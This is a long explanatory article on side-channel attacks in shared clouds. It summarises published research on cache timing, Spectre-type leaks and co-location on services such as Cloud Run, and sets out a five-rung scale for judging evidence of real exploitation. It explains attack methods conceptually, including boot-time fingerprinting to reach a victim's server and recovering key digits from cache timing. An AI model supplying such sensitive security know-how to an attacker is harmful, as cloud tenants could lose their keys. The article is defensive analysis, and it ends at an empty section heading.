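# Side-channel attacks on shared clouds: published research and real-world exploitation

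## How one cloud customer can leak data to another, and what counts as exploitation

A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes, that leaks information. Cloud providers run the work of many customers, called tenants, on the same machines, so a side channel can leak one tenant's data to another. An attack in which one tenant obtains another's data is a cross-tenant attack. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) opened this area of research by showing that a stranger could rent space on the same Amazon server as a chosen target and roughly measure how busy the target was. Researchers have since published many stronger attacks, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a criminal or a spy ever used one against a cloud customer.

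### What tenants share

A single customer's program seldom keeps a large server busy, so a provider can put several customers on one server and sell the same hardware several times over. In SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*, security researchers describe the providers' business as "remote code execution as a service". Remote code execution means running one's own program on somebody else's computer. Cloud customers can do this without breaking in, as an intruder would have to, because they pay for access by the hour.

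A virtual machine (VM) behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the software that runs several VMs on one physical computer and keeps them apart. When a program inside a VM uses a memory address, the processor translates that address twice, first into what the VM treats as physical memory and then into a location in the real memory chips. The hypervisor controls the second translation, so one VM ordinarily cannot address another's memory.

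Some services don't give each customer a separate VM, because sharing is faster. Cloudflare Workers, for example, runs customers' small JavaScript programs in data centres close to web users. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of tenants can share a single operating-system process. The JavaScript engine keeps their data separate, and since September 2025 the hardware has also restricted access to each tenant's memory.

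In both arrangements, tenants share the parts of the processor designed to save time. The most important is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in "lines", typically of 64 bytes. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, by Liu, Yarom and colleagues, gives typical access times. Each processor core has its own first-level (L1) cache, which takes about 4 clock cycles to access. A much larger last-level cache serves all the cores on the chip and takes about 40. If the data isn't there either, fetching it from main memory takes more than 150 additional cycles.

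Cloud providers generally don't run different tenants on the same core at the same time (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, 2024). This keeps a simple eavesdropper out of the L1 cache, but everyone on the chip still shares the last-level cache. Cores also contain branch predictors, circuits that use a program's earlier decisions to guess the next one. Processor makers have tried to stop one VM's history from influencing guesses made elsewhere, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that separation incomplete, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

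### Reading a key from the cache

A timing leak is a side channel in which the time an operation takes depends on a secret. Caches can leak this way because reading a line is faster when it is in the cache. In Prime+Probe, the technique Liu and colleagues used, the attacker first fills one small section of the last-level cache with their own data. They wait while the victim works, then time how long it takes to read the same data again. A fast read means the data stayed in the cache, while a slow one means something pushed part of it out, most likely the victim using a line that belongs in the same section. The attacker can learn that the victim used such a line, but not what it contained.

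That single fact can be enough to recover an encryption key. Some encryption programs raise a number *b* to a secret power *e* by working through the binary digits of *e* from left to right. For every digit the program squares its running result. If the digit is 1, it also multiplies by *b*. Take *e* = 11, which is 1011 in binary:

- digit 1: square, multiply (result *b*)
- digit 0: square (result *b*²)
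- digit 1: square, multiply (result *b*⁵)
- digit 1: square, multiply (result *b*¹¹)

An attacker who watches only the section of cache that holds the squaring code sees four bursts of activity. The gaps between them are long, short, long. A multiplication fills each long gap, so the first three digits are 1, 0, 1. No squaring follows the last digit, but the attacker can try both values.

Liu and colleagues did this to GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, whose secret power in their test was 403 binary digits long. They divided time into slots of 5,000 cycles. A gap of about six slots meant a 0 and one of 16 or 17 meant a 1, a difference of nearly 20 microseconds on their 2.9 GHz server. On that server, they needed about 240 runs of the victim program to find the right section of cache. They then recorded 959 runs and threw out 297 because the recovered number was plainly too long or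 too short. The rest contained varying numbers of wrong digits. Noise tends to corrupt different digits in different runs, so an attacker who can observe the same key in use many times can compare the runs and keep the most common value for each digit.

The leak in that example comes from how the victim's programmer wrote the code. If the code performed the same operations whatever the key, this attacker could not learn the key by timing them.

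Transient execution attacks remove that limit. A processor predicts which way a program will branch, runs ahead, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work still leaves lines in the cache, which Schwarzl and Pedersen compare to the footprints of a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back. An attacker who can cause a wrong prediction can make the processor fetch a secret it should not have accessed and use one bit of that secret to choose which line to load next. The processor then discards the secret, but the line stays in the cache, and its access time reveals the bit. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, works this way. In L1TF, a related attack, a memory access that should fail briefly returns whatever the core's L1 cache holds at that address. An attacker may be able to read a victim's memory even if the victim's code has no flaws.

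### Where the attacker stands

All of these techniques require a foothold near the victim. Co-location means that the attacker's and the victim's work run on the same physical machine or in the same process, so Ristenpart and colleagues divided a cloud attack into two steps, placement and extraction. Published attacks start from quite different footholds, and only some of these let one tenant extract data from another.

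In the classic attack, the attacker runs a virtual machine on the same host as the victim. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, assumes an attacker who rents a VM like any other customer, has full control inside it, and knows nothing about the provider's hypervisor or its defences. Reading a neighbour's VM from there is cross-tenant by definition. Reading the hypervisor's memory often exposes other customers' data too. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls*, a guide to which processor defences an administrator needs, warns that the kernel keeps all physical memory mapped, so protecting VMs from one another also requires protecting the host from its guests.

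An attack is also cross-tenant when the two tenants' code runs in the same process, which puts them even closer together. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) read a login token out of another Cloudflare Worker at up to 12 bits per second. They call the attack "remote", which can mislead because the attacking code ran in the victim's own process. Only its clock was elsewhere, because Cloudflare freezes the clock that tenants' programs can see.

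A third attacker already has a program running inside the victim's own machine, perhaps through a compromised web application, and wants to read other programs or the operating system there. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google told customers with VMs on AMD's "Turin" processors to patch three flaws of this sort. Google had already blocked leaks between VMs and from host to VM, so data could still leak only within one tenant's VM. Such a leak is not cross-tenant unless the tenant uses the VM to run code for its own customers, who might then read one another's data. The kernel documentation lists transient scheduler attacks, the family to which the Turin flaws belong, under both leaks between programs and leaks between VMs, so the same flaw can allow attacks that are cross-tenant and attacks that are not.

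The cloud operator may itself be the attacker. Ristenpart and colleagues treated the provider as trusted, but processor makers now sell "confidential" VMs meant to keep even the provider out. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors due to appear at a 2027 security conference, allows privileged software on the host to recover data from such VMs. This is a serious failure for a customer who bought a confidential VM, but it is not a cross-tenant attack, because the attacker controls the host and is not another customer on it.

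The last kind of attacker is a remote client, who runs no code near the victim and only sends requests and times the answers. The network obscures small timing differences, but Schwarzl and colleagues cite recent work that distinguished delays of about 200 microseconds on websites. Whether a remote client's attack is cross-tenant depends on the service. Someone timing a shop's login page is an outsider, but someone timing an AI service that reuses stored work from other customers' prompts is a tenant and may learn another tenant's text.

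### Five rungs of evidence

News reports tend to describe a laboratory result and a theft in much the same words, so it helps to fix what has to be true for an attack to count as more than a demonstration. The evidence for a given attack can reach any of five rungs:

1. The attack works in a laboratory, on machines the researchers control.
2. It works on a production cloud, against a victim the researchers set up themselves.
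3. A working tool circulates, so that people other than its authors can run the attack.
4. Reliable evidence confirms that somebody used it against a victim who did not agree to it.
5. Reliable evidence confirms that somebody used it across tenants in a cloud.

Exploitation in the wild begins at rung 4. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, draws nearly the same line for its catalogue of exploited flaws. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies when there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, including those against decoy machines, so the catalogue's threshold is slightly lower than rung 4. Security research and proof-of-concept code do not qualify.

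CISA's definition of exploitation also fits clouds awkwardly. A tenant who mounts a side-channel attack runs the malicious code on a machine they have paid to use, and the victim's VM never executes it. It is still reasonable to count this as exploitation, because renting a machine doesn't give a tenant permission to read other tenants' data. But before listing a flaw in its catalogue, CISA also requires an official vulnerability number and a clear remedy that users can apply, and a timing leak that a provider quietly fixes in its own service may have neither. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore stronger evidence against exploitation for processors and packaged software than for hosted services.

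CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* describes the coarser scale used in the industry's standard system for scoring flaws, with the values unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked. The scale has no separate value for a demonstration on a production cloud or for an attack that crosses between tenants, the two distinctions that matter most here.

The step from rung 1 to rung 2 is large because laboratory machines are quiet, and providers could reasonably doubt that anyone would pick out a signal among the activity of other tenants. Zhao and colleagues report that Amazon, in its security paper for EC2, ruled out attacks through the last-level cache as impractical. The researchers then carried one out on Google's Cloud Run, recovering a median of 81% of the targeted secret bits in about 19 seconds once they shared a host with the victim. On rung 2, however, researchers still choose many of the conditions.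 Zhao and colleagues picked a victim with a known weakness in its encryption code, and the Cloudflare team planted the token it later stole. Ethics requires something of the kind, but a real attacker would have to find both the victim and the secret.

Rung 3 means that attack code is available, which is little evidence that anyone has used it. Zhao and colleagues published their code, and so did Hertogh and colleagues, whose attack took a web server's private key from another VM on Google Cloud. An attack can reach rung 3 without reaching rung 2, since a tool may circulate for a flaw that no one has shown to be exploitable in a cloud. A breach through an ordinary software bug belongs on none of the five rungs, even when it has the same result. For instance, the flaw described in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) exposed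 host memory at the web-hosting company Vercel without a side channel.

Rung 2 now includes attacks on Google's virtual machines, Cloud Run and Cloudflare Workers. No rung 5 case is publicly known. Cloudflare, for example, found no indicators that anyone had exploited its weakness over three years. A provider or an intelligence service might still know of a case and keep it quiet.

There are three possible explanations for why rung 2 has many entries and rung 5 has none. The first is that the attacks are too difficult. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind *Rain*, lists the usual reasons for doubting that they matter, which are that they demand rare expertise, leak data slowly and unreliably, and require the attacker to share a processor with the victim. If those obstacles have held attackers back, each published improvement in technique weakens the protection a little. The second is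 that attackers are capable but have easier ways in, such as stolen passwords, and then the danger would grow as those ways close. The third is that some attacks have already succeeded unnoticed, in which case the empty rung is little evidence of safety.

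## What has been published and what has been caught

Researchers disclose new attacks on cloud processors every few months. Most would not let an ordinary customer steal another's data, although headlines often suggest otherwise. The lack of known thefts is more surprising if many of these attacks need only the access that an ordinary paying tenant has.

### Attacks that can reach a neighbour

In July 2025 AMD disclosed a family of flaws called transient scheduler attacks (TSA). According to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), instruction timing can sometimes let an attacker infer data belonging to other software on the processor. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes the tests that exposed the problem. The researchers' tool checks whether data leaks across the barriers between programs, VMs and the operating system. It found all six known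 leaks that were possible in their test set-ups, and four new ones. One of the new leaks let a VM learn any bit of another VM's memory that the other VM had already brought into the cache.

This leak comes from a shortcut in AMD's L1 cache, which can keep a line in any of several slots. To avoid checking every slot, the processor guesses the right one from a short code computed from the address. *SKYFALL* explains that different addresses can produce the same code, so the processor may briefly pick up a neighbour's data before a full check of the address catches the mistake. The time taken by the instructions that follow depends on that data.

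*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* calls the potential impact high because the attacker can choose what to read. But this is a laboratory result (rung 1), and the attacker has to run on the victim's core while the data is still in its L1 cache. Cloud providers don't usually let two tenants use a core at once, so the attacker would probably have to take over the core just after the victim left it.

AMD had said that its newer Zen 5 processors, which include Turin, didn't have the two main TSA flaws. It corrected that in November 2026, sixteen months after the first disclosure, and disclosed a third flaw that may expose data in the L1 cache. The Hacker News reports that AMD classifies all three as highly complex to exploit, and that Google rates the issue as medium. Google has blocked leaks between VMs on its cloud, but tenants may still be able to read one another's data on clouds that haven't.

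VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, can be launched from an ordinary rented VM. The attacker trains the processor's branch predictor so that, while running the hypervisor's software on the host, the processor speculatively executes code that loads a secret. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025), an article for the security company Kaspersky, reports that the attack read host memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, with almost no errors. The researchers recovered an encryption key. Root writes that this opens a direct path to neighbouring VMs, but the researchers demonstrated theft only from the host.

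Root nevertheless considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because confidential VMs encrypt their memory and Linux developers have released a fix. The encryption helps only customers who use confidential VMs, so the fix matters more. Root also writes that among Intel's processors the attack works only on the Coffee Lake generation, from 2017. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists several Intel families as affected, including Alder Lake and newer. Root is describing the published attack, while the kernel developers are describing the underlying weakness, so the longer list is the better guide for operators. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing defences can deal with the problem.

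The attack on Cloudflare Workers went further than either of these because it read a planted token while running as another tenant on a production service. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that it was 360 times as fast as a 2021 attack on the same service. Cloudflare says it has since blocked the attack.

### Attacks that need more than a tenant has

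Other attacks begin with a program already running on the victim's machine. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) targets just-in-time compilers, which turn a program into machine code while it runs and later reuse the same memory for other code. The branch predictor can still hold the old code's starting address. When new code occupies that memory, the processor may briefly jump into the middle of it and skip a safety check.

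VUSec used this to read the Linux kernel's memory on recent Intel processors at 8 bytes per second, despite all the defences switched on at the time. Reading a single gigabyte at that speed would take about four years. The exploit therefore follows the kernel's list of running programs, reading one address at a time, until it finds the program that holds a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. TONTOU, another Spectre-type attack, also targeted the administrator's password. Antipov (2026), in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*, reports that it took about 18 minutes at 5.47 bytes per second. That is long enough to read about 5,900 bytes, far more than a password, so most of that time presumably goes to finding the password.

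Branch Target Reuse could become a cross-tenant attack on a service that runs several customers' scripts in one process. VUSec tried it on GraalVM, an Oracle product that can run untrusted scripts in a sandbox, but GraalVM's own housekeeping wiped the old predictions before the researchers could use them. They think better timing might solve this. Oracle has since deployed a defence.

The largest group of recent attacks targets confidential VMs. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that appeared in the same week of November 2026. In SKYFALL, a malicious hypervisor makes a VM fail to start. By then the processor has cached part of the VM's saved state, and the hypervisor uses the TSA flaws to read what is left. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, after altering their test VM to pause when the key was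 exposed. They say a real attacker could instead advance the VM in small steps until it reached that point.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on confidential VMs that doesn't use a side channel. While the server starts up, a security chip writes a table recording who may use each page of memory. The attacker redirects those writes to a graphics card, which leaves part of the real table blank, and can then read and change a confidential VM's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, but it requires control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up software. The researchers say it gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary VMs, which already have to trust their host.

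Like Mior, four other attacks on confidential VMs tamper with the machine. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) corrupted the same table in a different way. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) altered the register that a program uses to find its place in memory. Fabricked, from April 2026, also relies on a malicious host, and Uko notes in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* that it does not put standard cloud workloads at risk. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a small circuit board attached to the server's memory to silently discard data that the processor tried to save.

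The table also includes an AMD flaw in the circuit that divides decimal numbers. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042081* (2026) rates its severity as low. A dash means the leak rate is missing.

| Disclosure | What the attacker needs | Leak rate | Reaches another tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD TSA flaws, July 2025 | A VM on the victim's core | – | Yes, in the laboratory |
| VMScape, September 2025 | A rented VM | 32 bytes per second | Reaches the host, and possibly other tenants from there |
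| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Control of the host | – | No |
| StackWarp, 2026 | Control of the host | – | No |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host | – | No |
| AMD divider flaw, April 2026 | A program on the victim's machine | – | Not shown |
| Cloudflare Workers, August 2026 | Code in the victim's process | Up to 12 bits (1.5 bytes) per second | Yes, in production |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Physical access to the server | – | No |
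| Branch Target Reuse, September 2026 | A program on the victim's machine | 8 bytes per second | Not shown |
| TSA on Turin, November 2026 | A program on the victim's core | – | Possibly, if the provider hasn't applied the fixes |
| SKYFALL, November 2026 | Control of the host | – | No |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up software | – | No |

Four of these twelve disclosures show one tenant obtaining another's data, but only the Cloudflare attack did so on a production service. In a second production case, not among the twelve, Hertogh and colleagues stole a key from another VM on Google Cloud. Six of the other eight disclosures require control of the host or physical access to it.

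Academic work on branch predictors has produced more techniques. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) presents new ways to extract secrets from separate software on the same processor, and Rong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUPY+PROBE*, describe a leak between privilege levels. An attacker could build on such work, but would have to develop a new technique further before using it against a cloud customer.

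A thief therefore has far fewer attacks available than there are headlines, which makes the absence of known thefts less puzzling. Having fewer attacks to face doesn't make tenants safe, since a thief needs only one that works.

### The closest known cases

The first scare came within weeks of Spectre's disclosure in January 2018. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to scan. Three security firms noticed a rise in uploads that used Spectre or Meltdown, a related flaw disclosed at the same time. Some people feared that criminals were experimenting. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* recounts that the files were harmless variations on the researchers' test code. Nobody found evidence of an attack. Such code proves that a flaw exists but isn't a working tool for theft, so these samples belong on rung 1.

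Two files uploaded to VirusTotal in February 2021, one for Linux and one for Windows, were more serious. Julien Voisin, a French security researcher, analyzed the Linux program in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021). By default, the program copied the file where Linux stores scrambled versions of users' passwords, which took a couple of minutes on a vulnerable machine in Voisin's lab. None of VirusTotal's antivirus programs had flagged the Linux program before Voisin wrote about it.

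Other researchers soon linked the files to CANVAS, a commercial kit that security testers use to break into systems with the owner's permission. Its maker, Immunity, had offered a Spectre exploit to some clients on 1 February 2018, about a month after the flaw became public. The Record concluded that the uploads most likely came from pirated copies of CANVAS, which had circulated in private Telegram channels since at least October 2020. The exploit belongs on rung 3 because both paying customers and people who trade in stolen hacking tools had it.

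The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the Spectre exploit in an attack, but expected the code to spread to malware authors. More than five years later, no confirmed attack using it is publicly known. This is weak evidence that difficulty isn't the only thing stopping attackers, since anyone with a pirated copy could run the exploit without understanding Spectre.

The evidence is weak, however, because the tool worked on few machines by then. It seems to have relied on a Linux weakness that developers fixed in 2018. It also exited on any computer with SMAP, a processor feature that limits the kernel's access to ordinary programs' memory. And it read files only from the machine it was running on, so a cloud tenant couldn't have used it to steal data from another tenant's VM.

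### Timing leaks as a helper step

The CANVAS exploit contained a second timing leak, which may matter more to ordinary attackers than Spectre. Linux loads its kernel at a different memory address each time the computer starts. This defence, called kernel address-space layout randomisation (KASLR), makes software bugs harder to exploit because an attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory still has to find the right address.

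On some systems the exploit looked up the address in a file that Linux left readable. Otherwise it made the processor fetch various addresses in advance and timed each request, since the time depends on whether the kernel is using the address. Gruss and colleagues had published this technique some years earlier, and Voisin found that it still worked on an up-to-date Linux system in 2021.

An attacker with an ordinary kernel bug could use just this step of the exploit. They wouldn't steal any data through the timing leak, but they would learn from it where to strike. If someone did this to a real victim, the leak would reach rung 4. Voisin's sample doesn't put it there, because it shows what a tool could do, not that anyone used it on a victim. Such a case could be hard to find in the public record, since investigators would probably list it under the software bug that did the damage.

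### What the exploited-flaws catalogue can show

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws draws on a wider range of evidence than news reports do. The agency adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving evidence from researchers, vendors or partners, according to SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*. It also pays for threat-intelligence services, which report findings from malware and decoy machines. SecurityWeek found no public report of exploitation for some flaws in the catalogue, but CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited them all. An attack could therefore put a flaw in the catalogue even if the victim never disclosed it.

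The Hacker News reports that none of the three TSA flaws on Turin was in the catalogue on 12 November 2026. The CANVAS exploit used the first variant of Spectre, for which GCVE's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), a record updated on 28 May 2026, reproduces CISA's assessment, "Exploitation: none". These sources cover only four flaws, so the catalogue could still include another transient execution flaw.

CISA's rating of "none" for Spectre also deserves less weight than it seems to. The agency's scale has a separate value for flaws with public proof-of-concept code, which Spectre has had since 2018. "None" is therefore wrong even if nobody has ever used Spectre in an attack, which suggests that the agency hasn't looked at this entry closely.

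CISA's sources are also better suited to detecting ordinary break-ins. A decoy machine records what intruders do to it, and malware analysts study files found on victims' computers. Neither source is likely to catch a tenant who attacks from their own VM.

Even a leak in a processor may lack the official vulnerability number that the catalogue requires, because a leak is unlikely to get one if the manufacturer doesn't regard it as a vulnerability. When a researcher reported that certain instructions on AMD's Zen processors could leak information through their timing, AMD judged this a variant of known techniques, not a new vulnerability, and referred software developers to its existing advice.

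### What providers have said

Providers' statements about exploitation are narrower than they sound. In a 2026 entry in its *Security bulletins* about a bug in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, Google Cloud reported "no evidence of active customer exploitation in production environments". Google had set up monitoring on its hosts around the world to detect attempts. But the bug was an ordinary software error, and monitoring may detect attempts to exploit such an error more easily than a side-channel attack.

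Google Cloud says that nobody had found evidence of exploitation, or reported any to Google, for an AMD flaw that lets an attacker compromise confidential VMs, but the attacker must already have full control of the physical machine.

Google and AMD report no exploitation of the TSA side-channel flaws in Turin in their bulletins, according to The Hacker News. This is a weaker claim than saying they looked for exploitation and found none. Cloudflare did say this about its own cross-tenant weakness, covering three years.

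As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of one cloud tenant using a side channel to steal another's data. The latest reported attacks are demonstrations by researchers.

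## Reaching the victim's machine and reading through the noise

Cloud providers give two main reasons for doubting that side-channel attacks are practical: an attacker would struggle to get onto the victim's machine, and other customers' activity would then drown out the signal. In *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) say that their attack on Google Cloud Run refutes both. Cloud Run starts copies of a customer's program as requests arrive and shuts them down when demand falls. The researchers had earlier published the attack in two parts, one on reaching the victim's machine and one on reading its cache.

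### Getting onto the same machine

To spy through the last-level cache, an attacker needs a program running on the victim's server while the victim is working, but it doesn't have to be on the same core. Ristenpart and colleagues could use Amazon's network to work out which machines were close together. Providers have since given each customer a separate virtual network, which hides those clues. Cloud Run customers also can't choose a server or even a processor model.

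Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, therefore needed a way to recognise a server from the inside. Cloud Run's standard sandbox conceals how long the server has been running. Programs could still read a counter in the processor that starts at zero when the server boots and then ticks at a fixed rate:

boot time = current time − (count ÷ ticks per second)

A count of 1,728 trillion at 2 billion ticks per second, for example, means that the server started 864,000 seconds, or ten days, ago. Two servers seldom start in the same second, so the boot time and the processor model together make a good fingerprint. In 14 of the researchers' 15 tests with 800 copies of a program, the fingerprint sorted the copies by server without error. The true tick rate differs slightly from the advertised one, so the calculated boot time drifts. About a tenth of the fingerprints change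 within two days, which still leaves time to learn how Google places programs.

To check the fingerprints, the researchers made copies compete for the processor's random number generator, which other programs rarely use. Two copies that interfere with each other must be on the same server. Testing every pair of the 800 copies would have taken 319,600 tests and almost nine hours. They instead sorted the copies by fingerprint and then tested whole groups, which took a minute or two.

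This check works only if both programs take part, and a real victim's program wouldn't. A real attacker would have to send requests to the victim and look for matching activity in the cache of each server they had reached.

### How placement changes the odds

Google put 800 copies of one program on 75 servers, with 10 or 11 copies on most of them. When the same account launched more programs, they mostly went to the same servers, while other accounts got different ones. An attacker who doesn't know this can easily miss the victim's servers. The researchers launched 4,800 copies from one account against two victim accounts in each of three data centres. In four of the six cases, they didn't reach the victim. In the other two, they reached 81% and 100% of the victim's copies, because Google happened to favour many of the same servers for both the attacker and the victim.

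The attacker did far better after creating repeated bursts of demand, which led Google's scheduler to spread the busy programs onto extra servers. The table shows the results against victims running 100 copies.

| Data centre | Servers found | Servers the attacker reached | Victim's copies the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| us-west1 | 199 | 82% | 100% |
| us-east1 | 474 | 59% | 98–100% |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 53% | 61–90% |

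A larger fleet lowers the attacker's odds of reaching a victim, but by less when the victim runs several copies. If Google placed programs at random, an attacker on 53% of the servers would have a 53% chance of reaching a victim with a single copy. If the victim had five copies on different servers, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.47⁵, or about 2%. Large services are therefore easier to reach than small ones, and even the smallest victim in these tests ran 20 copies. In us-east1 the attacker did much better than it would have under random placement, presumably because the scheduler uses some servers more than others for all customers.

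Cloud Run also has a newer environment that runs each program in a small virtual machine, where the fingerprints are less precise. The attacker still reached between 41% and 97% of the victim's copies there. Each of these campaigns cost less than $30, but account limits may restrict attackers more than money does. Providers often limit new accounts to as few as 10 copies per program, and an attacker may need months of steady use to get a higher allowance.

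Reaching a victim's machine seems no harder on Microsoft's equivalent service. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) deployed 64 small programs that spread across 230 Azure Functions machines on average. They reached at least one of the victim's machines in all five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the method nearly always works, since a method that works 55% of the time would succeed all five times about once in twenty. The researchers also relied on matching boot-time fingerprints that the victim's own program reported to them, and they didn't try to steal anything.

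Their simulations are more useful for judging what providers could do. Random placement was a poor defence because an attacker who launches enough programs eventually lands beside the victim. A scheduler that groups programs by the software packages they need kept out every attacker who didn't exploit that rule, but an attacker who knew the victim's packages could use the rule to find the victim. Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler that puts a customer's programs on servers the customer already uses, and otherwise on the server with the fewest other customers. In a simulated fleet of 100 servers, 50 attacking accounts reached the victim 31% of the time under this scheduler, compared with 100% under one modelled on Cloud Run's.

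Providers can therefore make co-location harder or easier. Google's published response suggests that the company did not consider the Cloud Run findings very urgent. It received them in August 2023, classed them as an abuse risk, and gave them to its Trust & Safety team.

### Why the laboratory methods failed

A cache can sometimes be read despite noise. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) describes a hidden channel between two virtual machines that kept working despite other activity because it corrected its own errors. However, one machine was deliberately sending data to the other, and a victim wouldn't repeat messages or add error correction to help an attacker.

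Zhao and colleagues measured how much noise an attacker faces. Background activity accessed a given section of the last-level cache 0.29 times per millisecond on a quiet laboratory machine and 11.5 times per millisecond on Cloud Run, about 40 times as often. Waiting until early morning didn't help, perhaps because Google packs its work onto fewer servers when demand falls.

Noise causes errors even before the attacker starts watching the victim. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills a section of the cache with their own data, so they need to know which of their memory addresses belong to that section. The processor doesn't reveal this, so the attacker loads a test line, reads a batch of other addresses, and checks whether those reads pushed the test line out. If a neighbour's program pushed it out instead, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion. This happens more often the longer the test takes.

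Prime+Scope, a leading laboratory method, checks for a match after reading each address. It takes about 4.6 milliseconds to find the first match, during which neighbours touch the section about 53 times. Its success rate fell from 98.5% in the laboratory to 3.2% on Cloud Run. Group testing reads many addresses at once and takes about 0.13 milliseconds per test, but its best version still succeeded only 56% of the time on Cloud Run, down from 98.8% in the laboratory.

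These failures matter because the attacker may have to prepare many sections. The most common Cloud Run processor had 57,344, and group testing would have taken 14.6 hours to cover them. Cloud Run stopped programs after an hour at most, and some competing services stopped them after 10 to 15 minutes. The victim's copy might also shut down within minutes, forcing the attacker to start again somewhere else.

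Older clouds were easier to attack. In work published in 2016, İnci and colleagues also used Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, and recovered a complete 2048-bit RSA encryption key from another virtual machine on Amazon EC2. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why that attack wouldn't work in a modern cloud. It took a long time, and modern workloads often don't last long enough. It relied on "huge pages", large blocks of memory that reveal more about where a program's data sits in the cache, and Cloud Run doesn't offer them. And it needed a last-level cache that held a copy of everything in the cores' private caches, so that removing the shared copy also removed the victim's private copy. Intel dropped that design from its server chips with the Skylake generation. On newer chips, the attacker has to target a directory that keeps track of the private copies.

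Using the directory solved the problem of the new cache design, but the attacker still had to prepare the sections faster. The researchers noticed that a core's private second-level cache uses some of the same address digits as the last-level cache. By testing addresses there first, they could discard about 15 out of every 16. This shortened the later tests so much that even the older methods succeeded more than 96% of the time on a single section. When the researchers also used a faster search method, they prepared the entire cache in 2.4 minutes on average. They did this at the same level of noise, which had been an obstacle mainly because the earlier methods were slow.

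### What the attack recovered

As their victim, the researchers chose a program that created digital signatures with OpenSSL 1.0.1e, an obsolete version of a widely used encryption library. Its signature method, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. The two parts of the signature, *r* and *s*, are public, and *h* is a number calculated from the message. If *d* is the signer's private key and *n* is a fixed public number, then

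*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get the private key, *d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*. An attacker who learns only part of *k* can often still find *d* by combining several signatures.

The OpenSSL code worked through the 571 binary digits of *k* one at a time. It performed the same two operations for a 0 as for a 1, so the total running time did not reveal the digits. But the instructions for the two cases sat in different cache lines. In the version the researchers tested, the program used one line at the start of every step and again halfway through if the digit was 0. An attacker watching that line would see two uses for a 0 and one for a 1.

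First the attacker had to find the right section. In a 100-microsecond recording, the correct section showed 50 accesses and an unrelated one showed 48, so counting accesses could not distinguish them. But the victim's accesses had a regular rhythm. Each step took about 9,700 clock cycles, and the accesses could be 4,850 cycles apart, or roughly 410,000 per second. The researchers searched for that frequency with a standard signal-processing technique and found the right section in 94% of attempts.

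To catch every touch, the attacker also had to refill the section after each one before the next occurred. The more reliable version of Prime+Scope took about 6,000 cycles to refill it, longer than the gap between two touches. The researchers' own method took about 1,100 because it read the whole section at once.

They tried the complete attack on 52 pairs of programs that already shared a server, and saw a signal in 47. They recorded ten signatures from each of these. The median recording revealed 81% of the digits of *k*, or about 460 of 571, and the average was 68%. About 3% of the recovered digits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average, including the time to prepare the cache but not the time to get onto the server.

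Zhao and colleagues recovered the digits of *k* but not the private key, and cited earlier work for that final step. They also assumed that the attacker could make the victim sign by sending it requests, and knew where the vulnerable code was in its library. Both assumptions are plausible, since web services answer requests from strangers and anyone can download OpenSSL. The second made the attack much faster by cutting the number of sections to search from 57,344 to 896. When the researchers searched all 57,344, they found the right one in 74% of attempts, and the successful searches took three minutes on average.

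### How Amazon and AMD answered

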